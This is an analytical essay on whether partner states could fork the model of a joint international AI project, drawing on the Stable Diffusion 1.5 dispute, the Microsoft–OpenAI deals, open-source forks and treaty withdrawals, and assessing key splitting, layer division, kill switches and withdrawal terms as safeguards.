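Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Patrick Esser of the start-up Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, and the company Stability AI provided a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips to train the model, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. In August 2022 the partners released a version anyone could download. Users expected the next version, 1.5, within weeks, but Stability AI kept postponing it.

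On 20 October 2022, Runway itself published version 1.5 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to take it down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. In julien-c's public thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face said it didn't know what the two companies had agreed, marked the model's ownership as disputed, and invited both to explain themselves. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, denied any breach and thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI withdrew its request within about a day.

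Stability AI was in a weak position. The license on the earlier versions gave everyone a permanent, irrevocable right to change the model and pass it on, and version 1.5 was an earlier version with more training. Runway also didn't have to steal the model, because a Runway researcher had helped build it.

The companies had disagreed about caution as well as ownership. Daniel Jeffries, then Stability AI's chief information officer, wrote that the company was holding back because regulators and the public wanted stronger protection against illegal uses. Its partner didn't want to wait, and settled the matter for both companies.

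The partnership didn't recover. Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles* describes the two companies as having gone "from friends to foes". Stability AI released version 2.0 a month later without Runway, after filtering most of the nudity out of the training pictures, and many users stuck with 1.5. The quarrel didn't ruin Runway, which moved into video and had raised $237 million by 2023. In 2024 Runway deleted its page for version 1.5, but it couldn't withdraw the model because other people had copies and put them back up.

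This episode supports the prediction that easy exit tempts partners to leave. Runway had the file, the skills and a license, and it lost little by annoying a partner whose chips it could replace. Stability AI's chief executive put the computing bill for the original model at about $600,000. A state that left a frontier project would lose access to chips worth many billions, which should make it more reluctant to leave. States would presumably also agree in writing on who owns what, although a clear contract wouldn't have brought the file back.

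### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed at least $13 billion by 2023. It supplied the data centers and received a license to the models, but had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023, the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft. That day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, assured customers that the company had "full access to everything we need" (Nadella 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

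Nadella had been blunter in an interview that year, when he said that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, computing power and data (Windows Central). He was optimistic about the people, since the researchers who knew how to build the next model worked for OpenAI.

The morning after Altman's firing, Microsoft created a subsidiary to hire him and anyone who followed him, and to buy out their shares in OpenAI. One of OpenAI's co-founders estimated the cost at about $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. If the entire staff had left, the cost would have been about $32 million per employee, more than three times what Microsoft later paid per employee at Inflection.

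The board took Altman back after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him resigned. Nadella later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep its members from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's company (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

For those five days Microsoft had nearly everything it needed to leave, including the models, the chips and an open job offer to OpenAI's staff. The threat was credible and the board conceded, so the partnership survived. But the license may not have been the main reason. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) traces Microsoft's leverage mostly to cash. Microsoft had paid out only a fraction of what it had promised, and OpenAI couldn't easily move tens of millions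 of users to another company's data centers. A partner with the same license but no data centers would have had much less leverage.

#### Two new agreements in six months

Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models only until OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when that was. According to Fortune (2025), people saw this as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. OpenAI could thus have taken away rights that Microsoft had spent $13 billion on when they were worth the most.

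The companies closed the gap in October 2025 and changed the terms again in April 2026.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Exclusive, until AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel | No longer affects OpenAI's payments to Microsoft |
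| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a cap |
| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models | Mainly Microsoft's cloud | Mainly Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud, but Microsoft's first |

Microsoft (2025) also announced that it could now pursue AGI alone or with others. It held about 27% of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

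Under the October agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirms AGI. Its rights to the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them last through 2032. Microsoft could therefore go on using and adjusting OpenAI's models for at least two years after losing the right to learn how OpenAI makes new ones. Much like Dassault, OpenAI was apparently more willing to share its product than its know-how.

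Microsoft and OpenAI were soon in dispute again. In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon signed several agreements, including one that made Amazon's cloud the only outside provider of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. By March Microsoft was considering a lawsuit over the $50 billion deal, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). Microsoft didn't sue, and in April it let OpenAI sell through any cloud. OpenAI was already arranging to do so with Amazon and Google, as Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress (Microsoft, 2026).

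#### Looser, but still together

Microsoft has since used its freedom. In July 2026 it moved some features of its apps from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own (Stan, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, 2026). In October its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told employees that a new Microsoft base model with 2.8 trillion weights was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) reports that he based the comparison on technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. A partner with access to another company's model can evidently measure its own progress against it in ways outsiders can't. Suleyman's team built the new model within about two and a half years of arriving at Microsoft.

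Yet Microsoft hasn't left. It got $10 billion of its revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). In August, around 70% of its AI revenue still depended on OpenAI (Corden 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*).

On balance, the case supports the prediction that easy exit helps a partnership survive its disputes, though this partnership is now much looser. In 2023, Microsoft's ability to carry on alone helped force a settlement. In 2025 and 2026, the companies gave each other more freedom to work with rivals, which made their disputes somewhat less heated. The license did not stop OpenAI from turning to Amazon.

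Partner governments would lack some of what held Microsoft and OpenAI together. Microsoft owns more than a quarter of OpenAI, so leaving would damage its own investment, and both companies are subject to American courts, so either can credibly threaten to sue. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but no control over OpenAI (Redmondmag, 2026), whereas each partner government would want both. Governments also couldn't set up a subsidiary overnight and offer a partner's scientists $25 billion.

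### The right to fork open-source software

An open-source license lets anyone run, read, change and republish a program's code. The owner can put later versions under stricter terms but can't withdraw the permission for versions already released. Anyone who disagrees with the maintainers, who decide which changes go into the official version, can therefore fork the program. The fork usually takes a new name because the old one is a trademark. Programmers traditionally regarded forking as a last resort because it splits the developers between projects.

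In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (2012), Robles and González-Barahona examined 220 significant forks and recorded when and why each began and what became of both versions. Technical disagreements, often about new features, led to roughly a quarter of them. In about a fifth, the original developers had stopped work and someone else took over the code. Personal quarrels within the team caused fewer than one in ten. Forks had become more frequent over the years, and very few merged with the original again.

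The reasons for forking are encouraging for a joint AI project, since national derivatives can settle many technical disagreements. The rarity of mergers is less encouraging, because it suggests that partners who split usually don't reunite, even when all it would take is some work and swallowed pride. But the study necessarily leaves out disputes that ended without a fork, which matter most for judging whether easy exit keeps people together.

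*Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software* (Nyman and Lindman, 2013) argues that the possibility of a fork restrains whoever is in charge. A company that owns a program can't let it decay to sell a replacement, because its users would take the code and maintain it themselves. Project leaders who ignore their contributors also risk a fork. *Perspectives on Code Forking and Sustainability in Open Source Software*, an earlier paper by Nyman and others, compares the possibility of forking to an invisible hand that keeps code open and preserves the version that serves its users best.

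This argument is plausible but hard to test. If the threat of a fork deters maintainers from a bad decision, no fork occurs, so the best evidence would be a list of bad decisions that maintainers never made. One can at least look at what happened when maintainers made such decisions anyway.

#### OpenTofu and Valkey

Terraform is a program that companies use to set up their cloud servers. In August 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, replaced its open-source license with one that forbids rivals to build competing products on the code. Several of those rivals demanded the old license back, and when HashiCorp refused, they forked the last open version. They promised to pay for 18 full-time engineers for five years. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, took in the project as OpenTofu, which released its first stable version in January 2024, five months after the license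 change. In April 2024 HashiCorp accused the fork of copying newer code that was no longer open, which OpenTofu denied. HashiCorp didn't restore the old license, and IBM bought the company for $6.4 billion in 2025.

The company behind Redis, a database, also dropped its open license in March 2024, and the fork came faster this time. Eight days later, the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, with the support of Amazon, Google and Oracle. Valkey's first release followed within a month. The fork could move quickly because much of the team that wrote Redis moved to it. According to the news site LWN, Redis employees had written only about a fifth of the recent changes, and people at the Chinese company Tencent had written more.

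In May 2025 Redis again offered its software under an open-source license. Its chief executive wrote that the restrictive license had achieved its purpose, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own version, but had hurt relations with the community. Elastic, which makes search software, had also dropped its open-source license, in 2021, and Amazon forked the code. Elastic offered an open-source license again in 2024, saying its partnership with Amazon was stronger than ever.

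All three companies knew that a fork was legal and likely, and Redis and HashiCorp had seen it happen to Elastic, but they dropped their open licenses anyway. Actual forks had more effect than the possibility of one. Two of the three companies later returned to an open license, though none of the forks shut down as a result. Easy exit seems to protect the users and the code better than it protects the partnership. A company that relied on Redis in 2023 could still use an open, well-maintained version in 2025, but the people who used to build it together were split between two projects.

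Once Amazon had its own version of Elasticsearch, it and Elastic had less to fight about and got along better. Allied governments might also remain on decent terms after a fork, provided the fork didn't frighten the ones that stayed.

#### Forks that nobody planned

Programmers no longer see forking as the disaster they once did. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) identified 15,306 hard forks, or copies developed separately from the original, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also interviewed 18 owners of hard forks or of the original projects. Many regarded a hard fork as a useful alternative that didn't compete with the original. Hard forks often grew out of copies made to contribute changes, with no plan to split.

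National derivatives could drift away from the shared model in the same way. A country might adapt the model for its own civil service, send back fewer and fewer improvements because they no longer fit, and eventually find that it had effectively left, though it was still formally a member. Its partners would miss this if they watched only for announcements of withdrawal.

#### Why software is an imperfect guide

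Source code, unlike a model's weights, contains most of what a programmer needs to improve the program, so OpenTofu could continue with 18 engineers and no training run. The majority should therefore worry less about a threat to fork a model than about a threat to fork Redis, unless the departing member is rich or willing to use an old copy.

Users of open models behave differently from users of open software. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects and a review of earlier research. Users gather around a new model when it comes out, then soon move on to a newer one, instead of maintaining one model together for years. On Hugging Face, 1% of the models account for 99% of downloads. The most international of the early projects, the BigScience Workshop, brought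 together more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organizations to build the model BLOOM on a French supercomputer. They didn't fight over who would keep the model, since everyone could, but having it also gave them little reason to stay together.

The most serious difference is that a forked model can endanger the other parties, which is why the worked example sets the harm to them at 6. For most software, that harm would be close to zero. If somebody makes a bad fork of a database, the fork's users suffer, but people who stay with the original can ignore it, and at worst the original's owner loses customers. This probably explains much of the relaxed attitude that Zhou and colleagues found.

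### Leaving a treaty

Treaties involve the relevant kind of partner, states, and many let a member leave after giving notice. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals across some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, or roughly 25 a year worldwide. Some were routine, such as a state leaving an old labor convention because it had joined the new one.

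Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance against a bad bargain. Like Finke, he expects states to join more readily if they can leave, and he adds that they will accept more demanding terms. But the same clause makes every member's promise less reliable, because a member can leave as soon as keeping its promise becomes burdensome.

Easy exit can therefore raise a treaty's compliance rate without changing what states do. In 1997, for example, Jamaica withdrew from a protocol that let prisoners on death row complain to a United Nations committee, because the complaints delayed executions past a legal time limit. After withdrawing, it could keep its policy without breaking the protocol. The remaining members looked more law-abiding as a group, but the prisoners were worse off. A joint AI project could likewise have high compliance with its alignment target because every state that disliked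 the target had left with a copy of the model.

Helfer also thinks that threatening to leave can give a state more say, and that a group of states can leave and set up a rival arrangement. His most striking example of a rival arrangement is the World Trade Organization. In the mid-1990s the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement, GATT, for the new organization. Countries that didn't follow would have lost their guaranteed access to the two largest markets, so they accepted the whole package, including rules on patents that many had opposed. This was the closest a treaty comes to a fork, and the strongest members carried it out. The largest partner in a joint AI project could do something similar if it also had most of the chips.

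#### How often states leave, and what threats achieve

Withdrawal from international organizations is even rarer than withdrawal from treaties generally. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, in *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), found about 200 cases among 493 organizations since 1945, or around three a year. States were more likely to leave when their interests had diverged from those of other members, when the organization had fewer democracies, and when an important member had already left; nationalist governments were not the main cause.

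That last finding is worrying for anyone designing a joint project, because it fits the fear, from the bargaining examples, that one exit sets off others. The old rate of withdrawal may also no longer hold. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies in a single memorandum. That is a third of the withdrawals the study counted for all countries in about seventy years, though the figures aren't comparable because many of the 66 were United Nations offices without their own members.

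Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have since argued that states often use exit or the threat of it to bargain for reform, and that this works best for powerful states. Most of the famous successes are American. In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the fees that postal services pay one another, because the rules made it cheap to send small packages from China to America. In September 2019 the 192 members agreed to let the United States set its own fees from July 2020. It stayed, and promised the organization $40 million over five years.

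Sometimes a state has to leave before the other members believe its threat to do so. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977, complaining that politics had taken over its work, and the organization lost a quarter of its budget. The United States returned in 1980, when President Carter judged that the organization had improved enough.

Britain's experience with the European Union was worse. In February 2016, with a referendum approaching, David Cameron won some concessions, including limits on welfare payments to new arrivals from other member states. British voters were unimpressed and chose to leave by 52% to 48%. The other members had refused to change free movement itself, because they considered it a principle and other countries might have asked for the same. A majority that opposes AI targeting on principle could likewise refuse to compromise on it with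 an outvoted partner.

Overall, treaties give the better evidence for the view that easy exit lets partnerships last. States seldom leave, and the right to leave makes them less afraid to join. When a strong member threatens to leave, the threat sometimes leads to a reform that keeps it in, though small members gain less from such threats.

But a state that leaves a treaty has no product to take with it, so it doesn't face the main temptation in a joint AI project, which is to leave with a copy of the model. Britain had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and British companies had built important parts of the satellites. After the Brexit referendum, the EU barred Britain, as a future non-member, from full access to the encrypted signal meant for armed forces and emergency services. Britain would have kept the system if it had been a file on a British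 server. Instead, the government spent much of a £92 million budget studying a system of its own, which might have cost £3–5 billion, and gave up in 2020.

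## How a joint project can make its model harder or easier to fork

The EU could keep Britain away from Galileo's encrypted signal because it controlled the satellites and the keys. An AI project doesn't automatically get such control, since any partner that runs the model on its own chips has the whole model file. Founders can make forking harder by splitting the key that decrypts the model, dividing the model among countries, choosing where the chips go, or making it expensive to leave. They can make forking easier by promising every partner a copy.

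### Splitting the key

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights so that six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could read them. In a footnote to the newsletter version, it suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. The simplest form of the method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose three countries want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 5. They need a line that equals 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x. They calculate modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The line gives 8 at x = 1, 11 at x = 2 and 14 at x = 3, so the countries receive the shares 8, 0 and 3.

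The first and third countries can now recover the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the value goes from 8 to 3, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. Two steps add 6, so one step adds 3, and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. The first country could learn nothing about the secret from its own point alone, because lines through that point can have any value from 0 to 10 at x = 0.

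For nine founders, the project would use much larger numbers and a curve that takes six points to determine. The secret would be a short key that decrypts the weights, so the project wouldn't have to split a terabyte file. Any six founders could decrypt the weights together, and any four could block this by refusing, since only five would be left.

Each founder would hold one of the nine shares of the key, but the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs two-thirds. If six other founders broke the treaty and obtained the encrypted file, they could unlock the weights without the United States and fork the model together.

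A group that left could also lock the others out. If four founders left with their shares, the remaining five wouldn't have the six needed to open the stored model. To prevent this, the project would have to issue new shares as soon as members gave notice, while it still had six willing holders. It would also have to create the key jointly, which cryptographers know how to do, because anyone who created it alone could keep a copy.

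A more serious weakness of a split key is that it protects a running model much less than a stored one, because the weights have to be readable when the model runs. Computing with encrypted weights is far too slow for a frontier model, so the founders would have to unlock the weights inside a data center and keep them unlocked for months during training. Anyone who controlled the machines could copy the weights without any shares of the key. Some chips, including the H100, can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip. But researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken similar protections, and a host government can get physical access whenever it wants.

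### A model that no partner holds

The founders could also avoid ever putting all the weights in one place. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and developers often put different layers on different chips, each passing its results to the next. If those chips belong to different participants, each participant has only part of the model.

Pluralis Research has trained models in this way over the internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained a model with 8.6 billion weights, divided into seven parts, on 500 billion tokens. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 machines, most of them consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the model still learned almost as well as one trained in the ordinary way. The run used its computing power 63% as efficiently as a data center with H100s would have, so it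 needed about 1.6 times as much for the same training. States could probably do better, because they would connect data centers instead of home computers.

No contributor had the whole model, but Pluralis ran services that saved copies of it during training, so the company could presumably have assembled the whole model. Governments would have to decide who kept the backups, and whoever kept them could fork the model.

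A participant might also leave and rejoin under new names, collecting a different part each time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to stop this by regularly changing the parts so that old ones don't fit new ones. For example, a model might have two parts, one that multiplies by 6 and one that multiplies by 5, so that together they multiply by 30. Doubling the first number and halving the second changes the parts to 12 and 2.5, which together still multiply by 30. But someone who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it would have a model that multiplies by 15.

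The actual method uses matrices of weights instead of single numbers. If V is the last matrix in one part and U the first in the next, the participants pick a random invertible matrix T, replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and then discard T. The product is unchanged because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU.

On two models with about half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 such changes left the output practically the same. Changing the parts every 30 seconds slowed the running model by about 3%, and the method lengthened training by 1.6%. Long and colleagues also simulated a theft by combining parts taken at different moments. They found that repairing the result took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch.

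The cost of repairing the model would stop a group of volunteers, but it might not stop a state. The earlier estimate for a training run of 10^26 operations was $140 million, so a repair costing 60% as much would come to $84 million, about half the price of a Rafale. The state would also need suitable training data and people with the skills to do the work.

The protection also assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker has only a small share of the computing power, but the United States would host half of the chips in Forethought's project. Suppose the project split the model into seven parts and gave each part to ten machines chosen at random. A participant with half the machines would have a complete set of compatible parts more than 99% of the time. A participant with a ninth of the machines would have a complete set about 8% of the time, and would get another chance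 whenever the project reshuffled the machines.

Governments know who owns each data center, so they don't have to leave the split of the model to chance. They could assign each country fixed layers, much as each Eurofighter partner builds a wing or a piece of the fuselage. If the United States held only the first half of the layers and the other founders only the second half, neither side could fork the model alone. But one departure would stop the project, because neither side could continue without the other. Keeping copies of each part in several countries would solve that problem but make it easier for a small group to assemble the full model.

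Nobody has trained a frontier model this way. The Pluralis run took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, nearly 4,000 times fewer than 10^26. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a newer model with 13 billion weights from September 2026, but that was a systems test on only 62 billion tokens and took less computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that training over the internet at frontier scale is probably feasible, but that the groups doing it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A coalition of governments might have the chips, so the unsolved security problems would limit it more than chip supply.

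Long and colleagues admit that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety tests. Founders who used it to protect the agreed alignment target would therefore find it harder to tell whether their model had learned that target. The method does nothing to prevent distillation.

### Where the chips are and who can switch them off

Forethought would give the leaders of all nine founding countries kill switches, mainly to restrain the United States, which would host half the chips. A kill switch can stop a data center, but it can't delete a copy of the model that someone has already moved elsewhere. The host also controls the building, the electricity and the guards. A government planning to seize the project would look for the switch first and would have years to search.

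The switches also let any one leader stop everybody's work. If each of the nine leaders had a 1% chance per year of using the switch by mistake or in a quarrel, the project would have about a 9% chance per year of a needless shutdown. If two leaders had to act together, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance would fall to about a third of a percent. But a country that saw its partners being cut off would need to find an ally before it could use the switch.

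The milder variant, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those, avoids this problem. How much it restrains the United States depends on how many chips the other founders own. The eight other founders would hold 15% of the equity, or less than 2% each on average. If they owned chips in the same proportion, New Zealand could destroy all of its chips and hardly slow the project. If they instead owned the half of the chips outside the United States, together they could remove half of the project's computing power.

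A partner that owns chips on its own soil can also fork more easily, because it keeps them when it leaves. Forethought's draft treaty would make the right to buy frontier chips (H100s or better) a benefit of membership, so a country that left with a copy of the model could run it on the chips it had but couldn't add to them or replace them. This penalty would grow every year. It would work only if Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips and isn't a founding member in this plan, agreed to enforce it, and if China didn't sell its own chips to the country that left.

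The project might eventually build such rules into the chips, though founders who signed a treaty today could not rely on this. The chips could, for example, stop working unless the members renewed a digital license every few weeks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that an American government project explore controls built into chips as a way to verify international agreements.

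### Withdrawal terms in three joint projects

States have written rules for leaving joint projects before, and the rules are surprisingly mild.

| | Intelsat, 1971 | F-35, 2006 | GCAP, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 months | 90 days | Consultation, then 12 months |
| What the leaver pays | Its share of commitments approved before it gave notice | Contract costs caused by its exit, with its total payments capped at its agreed share | Its commitments up to the exit date, and any costs and claims still open |
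| Other terms | Gets the value of its investment back over time | Loses access to new production contracts | Must continue to protect secrets |

Intelsat offered departing members the most generous terms. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), a departing member lost its votes as soon as its notice arrived, but Intelsat then bought out its share at the current valuation. The member also kept rights it had already acquired. Intelsat could safely offer these terms because a country that left couldn't take a satellite with it.

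Members could set up separate satellites without leaving the organization. They had to consult it first, but it could only make recommendations, and they didn't have to consult anyone about satellites used solely for national security. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would let the outvoted country build its targeting model without leaving. But the country would still need a base model, and the others might not let it use theirs.

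The F-35 partners had more to lose. In testimony on openparliament.ca, which publishes Canadian parliamentary records, an official said that Canada had promised $550 million over the life of the program, and its partners had already planned how to spend the money. If Canada withdrew and bought no jets, it would have to compensate them. If it withdrew but still wanted the jets, it would have to buy them through the American government and pay extra fees. Canadian companies would finish their current orders, but the contracts would then "peter out", according to further testimony on openparliament.ca. The site also records that Canada expected a share of a fee that outside buyers such as Israel paid toward development, which it would presumably have lost too.

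The UK government's *Convention Establishment GCAP International Government Organisation* (2023) has the longest notice period, and it requires Britain, Italy and Japan to talk before any of them gives notice. All three must agree to dissolve the organization. They must settle disputes about the treaty by consultation and cannot take them to court.

Partners stayed in these projects more because leaving meant losing the product and the work than because of the withdrawal clauses. An AI treaty can't rely on that, because a departing partner could keep a copy of the model, so it would need rules about copies. Under Forethought's draft, the project owns all its models, so a partner that left with one would be breaking the treaty. But no inspector could prove that a government had deleted a file that fits on a portable drive. The project could cut off a partner's access to the weights on the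 day it gave notice, as Intelsat did with a departing member's voting rights, but a partner that expected this would copy the weights before giving notice.

A longer notice period would not help much either. Twelve months would give the other partners time to replace staff and chips, and several new models might come out in the meantime. But for another year, the departing partner would still know what the project was working on. The others could shut it out, but then they would have little reason to make it wait.

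### Money a leaver can't take back

Leicht would have the project keep the money of any member that left early, which is the opposite of what Intelsat did. This is easier to enforce than a fine, because the project already has the money and doesn't need to collect it from an unwilling government.

At the earlier figure of about $14 billion a year, each of nine equal partners would have about $42 billion in contributions at stake after three years. Forfeiture would therefore most discourage partners from leaving late, when they would also have a valuable model to take with them.

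But members of a failing project lose little by forfeiting their shares, and they probably want to leave. A government that leaves for national security reasons may accept a large financial loss. Leicht himself expects Washington to try to buy members out of the coalition, and it could add the value of their lost equity to its offer.

His other proposal is to commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start, so that a defector can't take them back. Money is the easiest to commit, because governments can pay it into a joint account, though parliaments dislike giving up control of future budgets. Data centers are harder, because a government can send police to seize a building on its own soil. The founders could get around this by having each country keep the chips it pays for in another country. Every government would then hold some of its partners' property, and could expect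 to lose its own if it seized theirs.

Countries might accept harsh terms more readily if the terms had an end date. Forethought describes its treaty as interim, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That is sensible in principle, but a country that loses its first important vote in 2028 could wait up to 17 years for the permanent arrangements.

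A lower class of membership might help more. Leicht suggests that interested countries outside the main coalition could pay for guaranteed access at a level below full membership, without full voting rights. If the rules let full members move down to this level, a government that no longer wanted to pay for full membership could keep its access without forking the model. This would do little for the country that wants a targeting model, because the shared model would still refuse targeting requests.

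### Promising every partner a copy

Founders could instead let partners leave with something useful. That could be less than Tapestry's full working model or Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models.

A joint project could give members the base model and keep the finished model. A country that wanted its own values in the model would get the version that is easiest to change, but would have to do the expensive post-training itself.

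Each copy of the model can also be stolen. Suppose each site that stores the weights has a 2% chance per year of losing them to a spy or hacker. With nine sites, the chance that at least one loses them in a given year is almost 17%. The model's security would depend largely on the least careful member, however careful the others were.

The project could reduce the damage by releasing finished models to members late, say after a year. Models become outdated so quickly that a year-old copy would rarely threaten the project's lead, but hospitals and ministries could use it to keep running if a partner cut them off from the newest model. In Forethought's plan, releasing weights is a major decision, so a minority of members could never be sure of getting them unless releases followed an automatic schedule.

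Delay doesn't make every model safe, however. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus this year can still do so next year. The founders could let a two-thirds majority stop a release for that reason, but the majority might then use the exception against a member it disagreed with. The delay would give the other members a year to change the outvoted country's mind, but it wouldn't prevent that country from getting its targeting model, since an old copy may be good enough for that.

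The project could also release a copy only in an emergency. Some companies that depend on a supplier's software have a third party hold the source code and hand it over if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI project could have a third party hold its weights and release them to any member whose access the others had cut off. Members would then argue about what counted as a cut-off. OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar problem with the definition of AGI and at one point gave the question to an independent panel, which would be a reasonable choice here too.

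A partner could have the right to national derivatives without receiving a copy of the model. It could send its examples to the project's data center, where the staff would fine-tune the model and run the national version alongside the shared one. This would suit a ministry of education, but a defense ministry probably wouldn't want to send its targeting data to another country, where its partners could read the data or switch off the national version.

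### Who ends up trapped

The barriers don't hold everyone equally. Here is how they might affect a small member that has lost a vote, and a largest member that hosts half the chips, if each wanted to leave with a working model:

| Measure | Small member | Largest member |
|---|---|---|
| Key that needs six of nine shares | Needs five allies | Could copy the weights while they run on its soil |
| Layers divided among countries | Has too few layers | Lacks some layers, unless the project assigned them at random |
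| Kill switches for all founders | Others could stop a copy that it runs in a project data center | Could disable the switches before it acted |
| Forfeited equity | Loses its stake | Loses the largest stake, but can best afford to |
| Automatic copy after a year | Can leave with an old model | Can leave with an old model, and train a new one soonest |

Except for dividing the layers, the measures that stop forks work best against the members whose departure would do the least harm. If the largest member can leave and the small ones can't, the largest has little reason to give way in a dispute. Founders who want strong barriers should therefore start with the ones that bind the host of the data centers, though the United States might refuse to join on those terms, as Forethought concedes about its kill switches.

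Guaranteed copies protect the minority, but they also give more parties a powerful model, and nobody can take the copies back. A treaty that unfairly traps a minority can at least be amended later. If the next model might be able to help kill millions of people, that difference matters more than anyone's bargaining position, and MacAskill is right to want the weights locked up.

The case for withholding copies from partners is weaker for models like those of late 2026. The best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so a partner that received the project's models a year late would get little that it couldn't download for free. The founders would lose almost nothing by promising now to share each model after a year, and the promise would reassure members that fear another Fable 5 cut-off.

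Promising members copies of the project's old models would become more dangerous if companies stopped publishing their best weights, because those models might then be far better than anything a thief or a departing member could find elsewhere. The treaty could include a safeguard, such as releasing a model to members only once an open model had come close to it on agreed tests. The founders would have to settle the tests and how close the open model must come in advance, because members that wanted the copy and members that wanted to withhold it would be unlikely to agree later.
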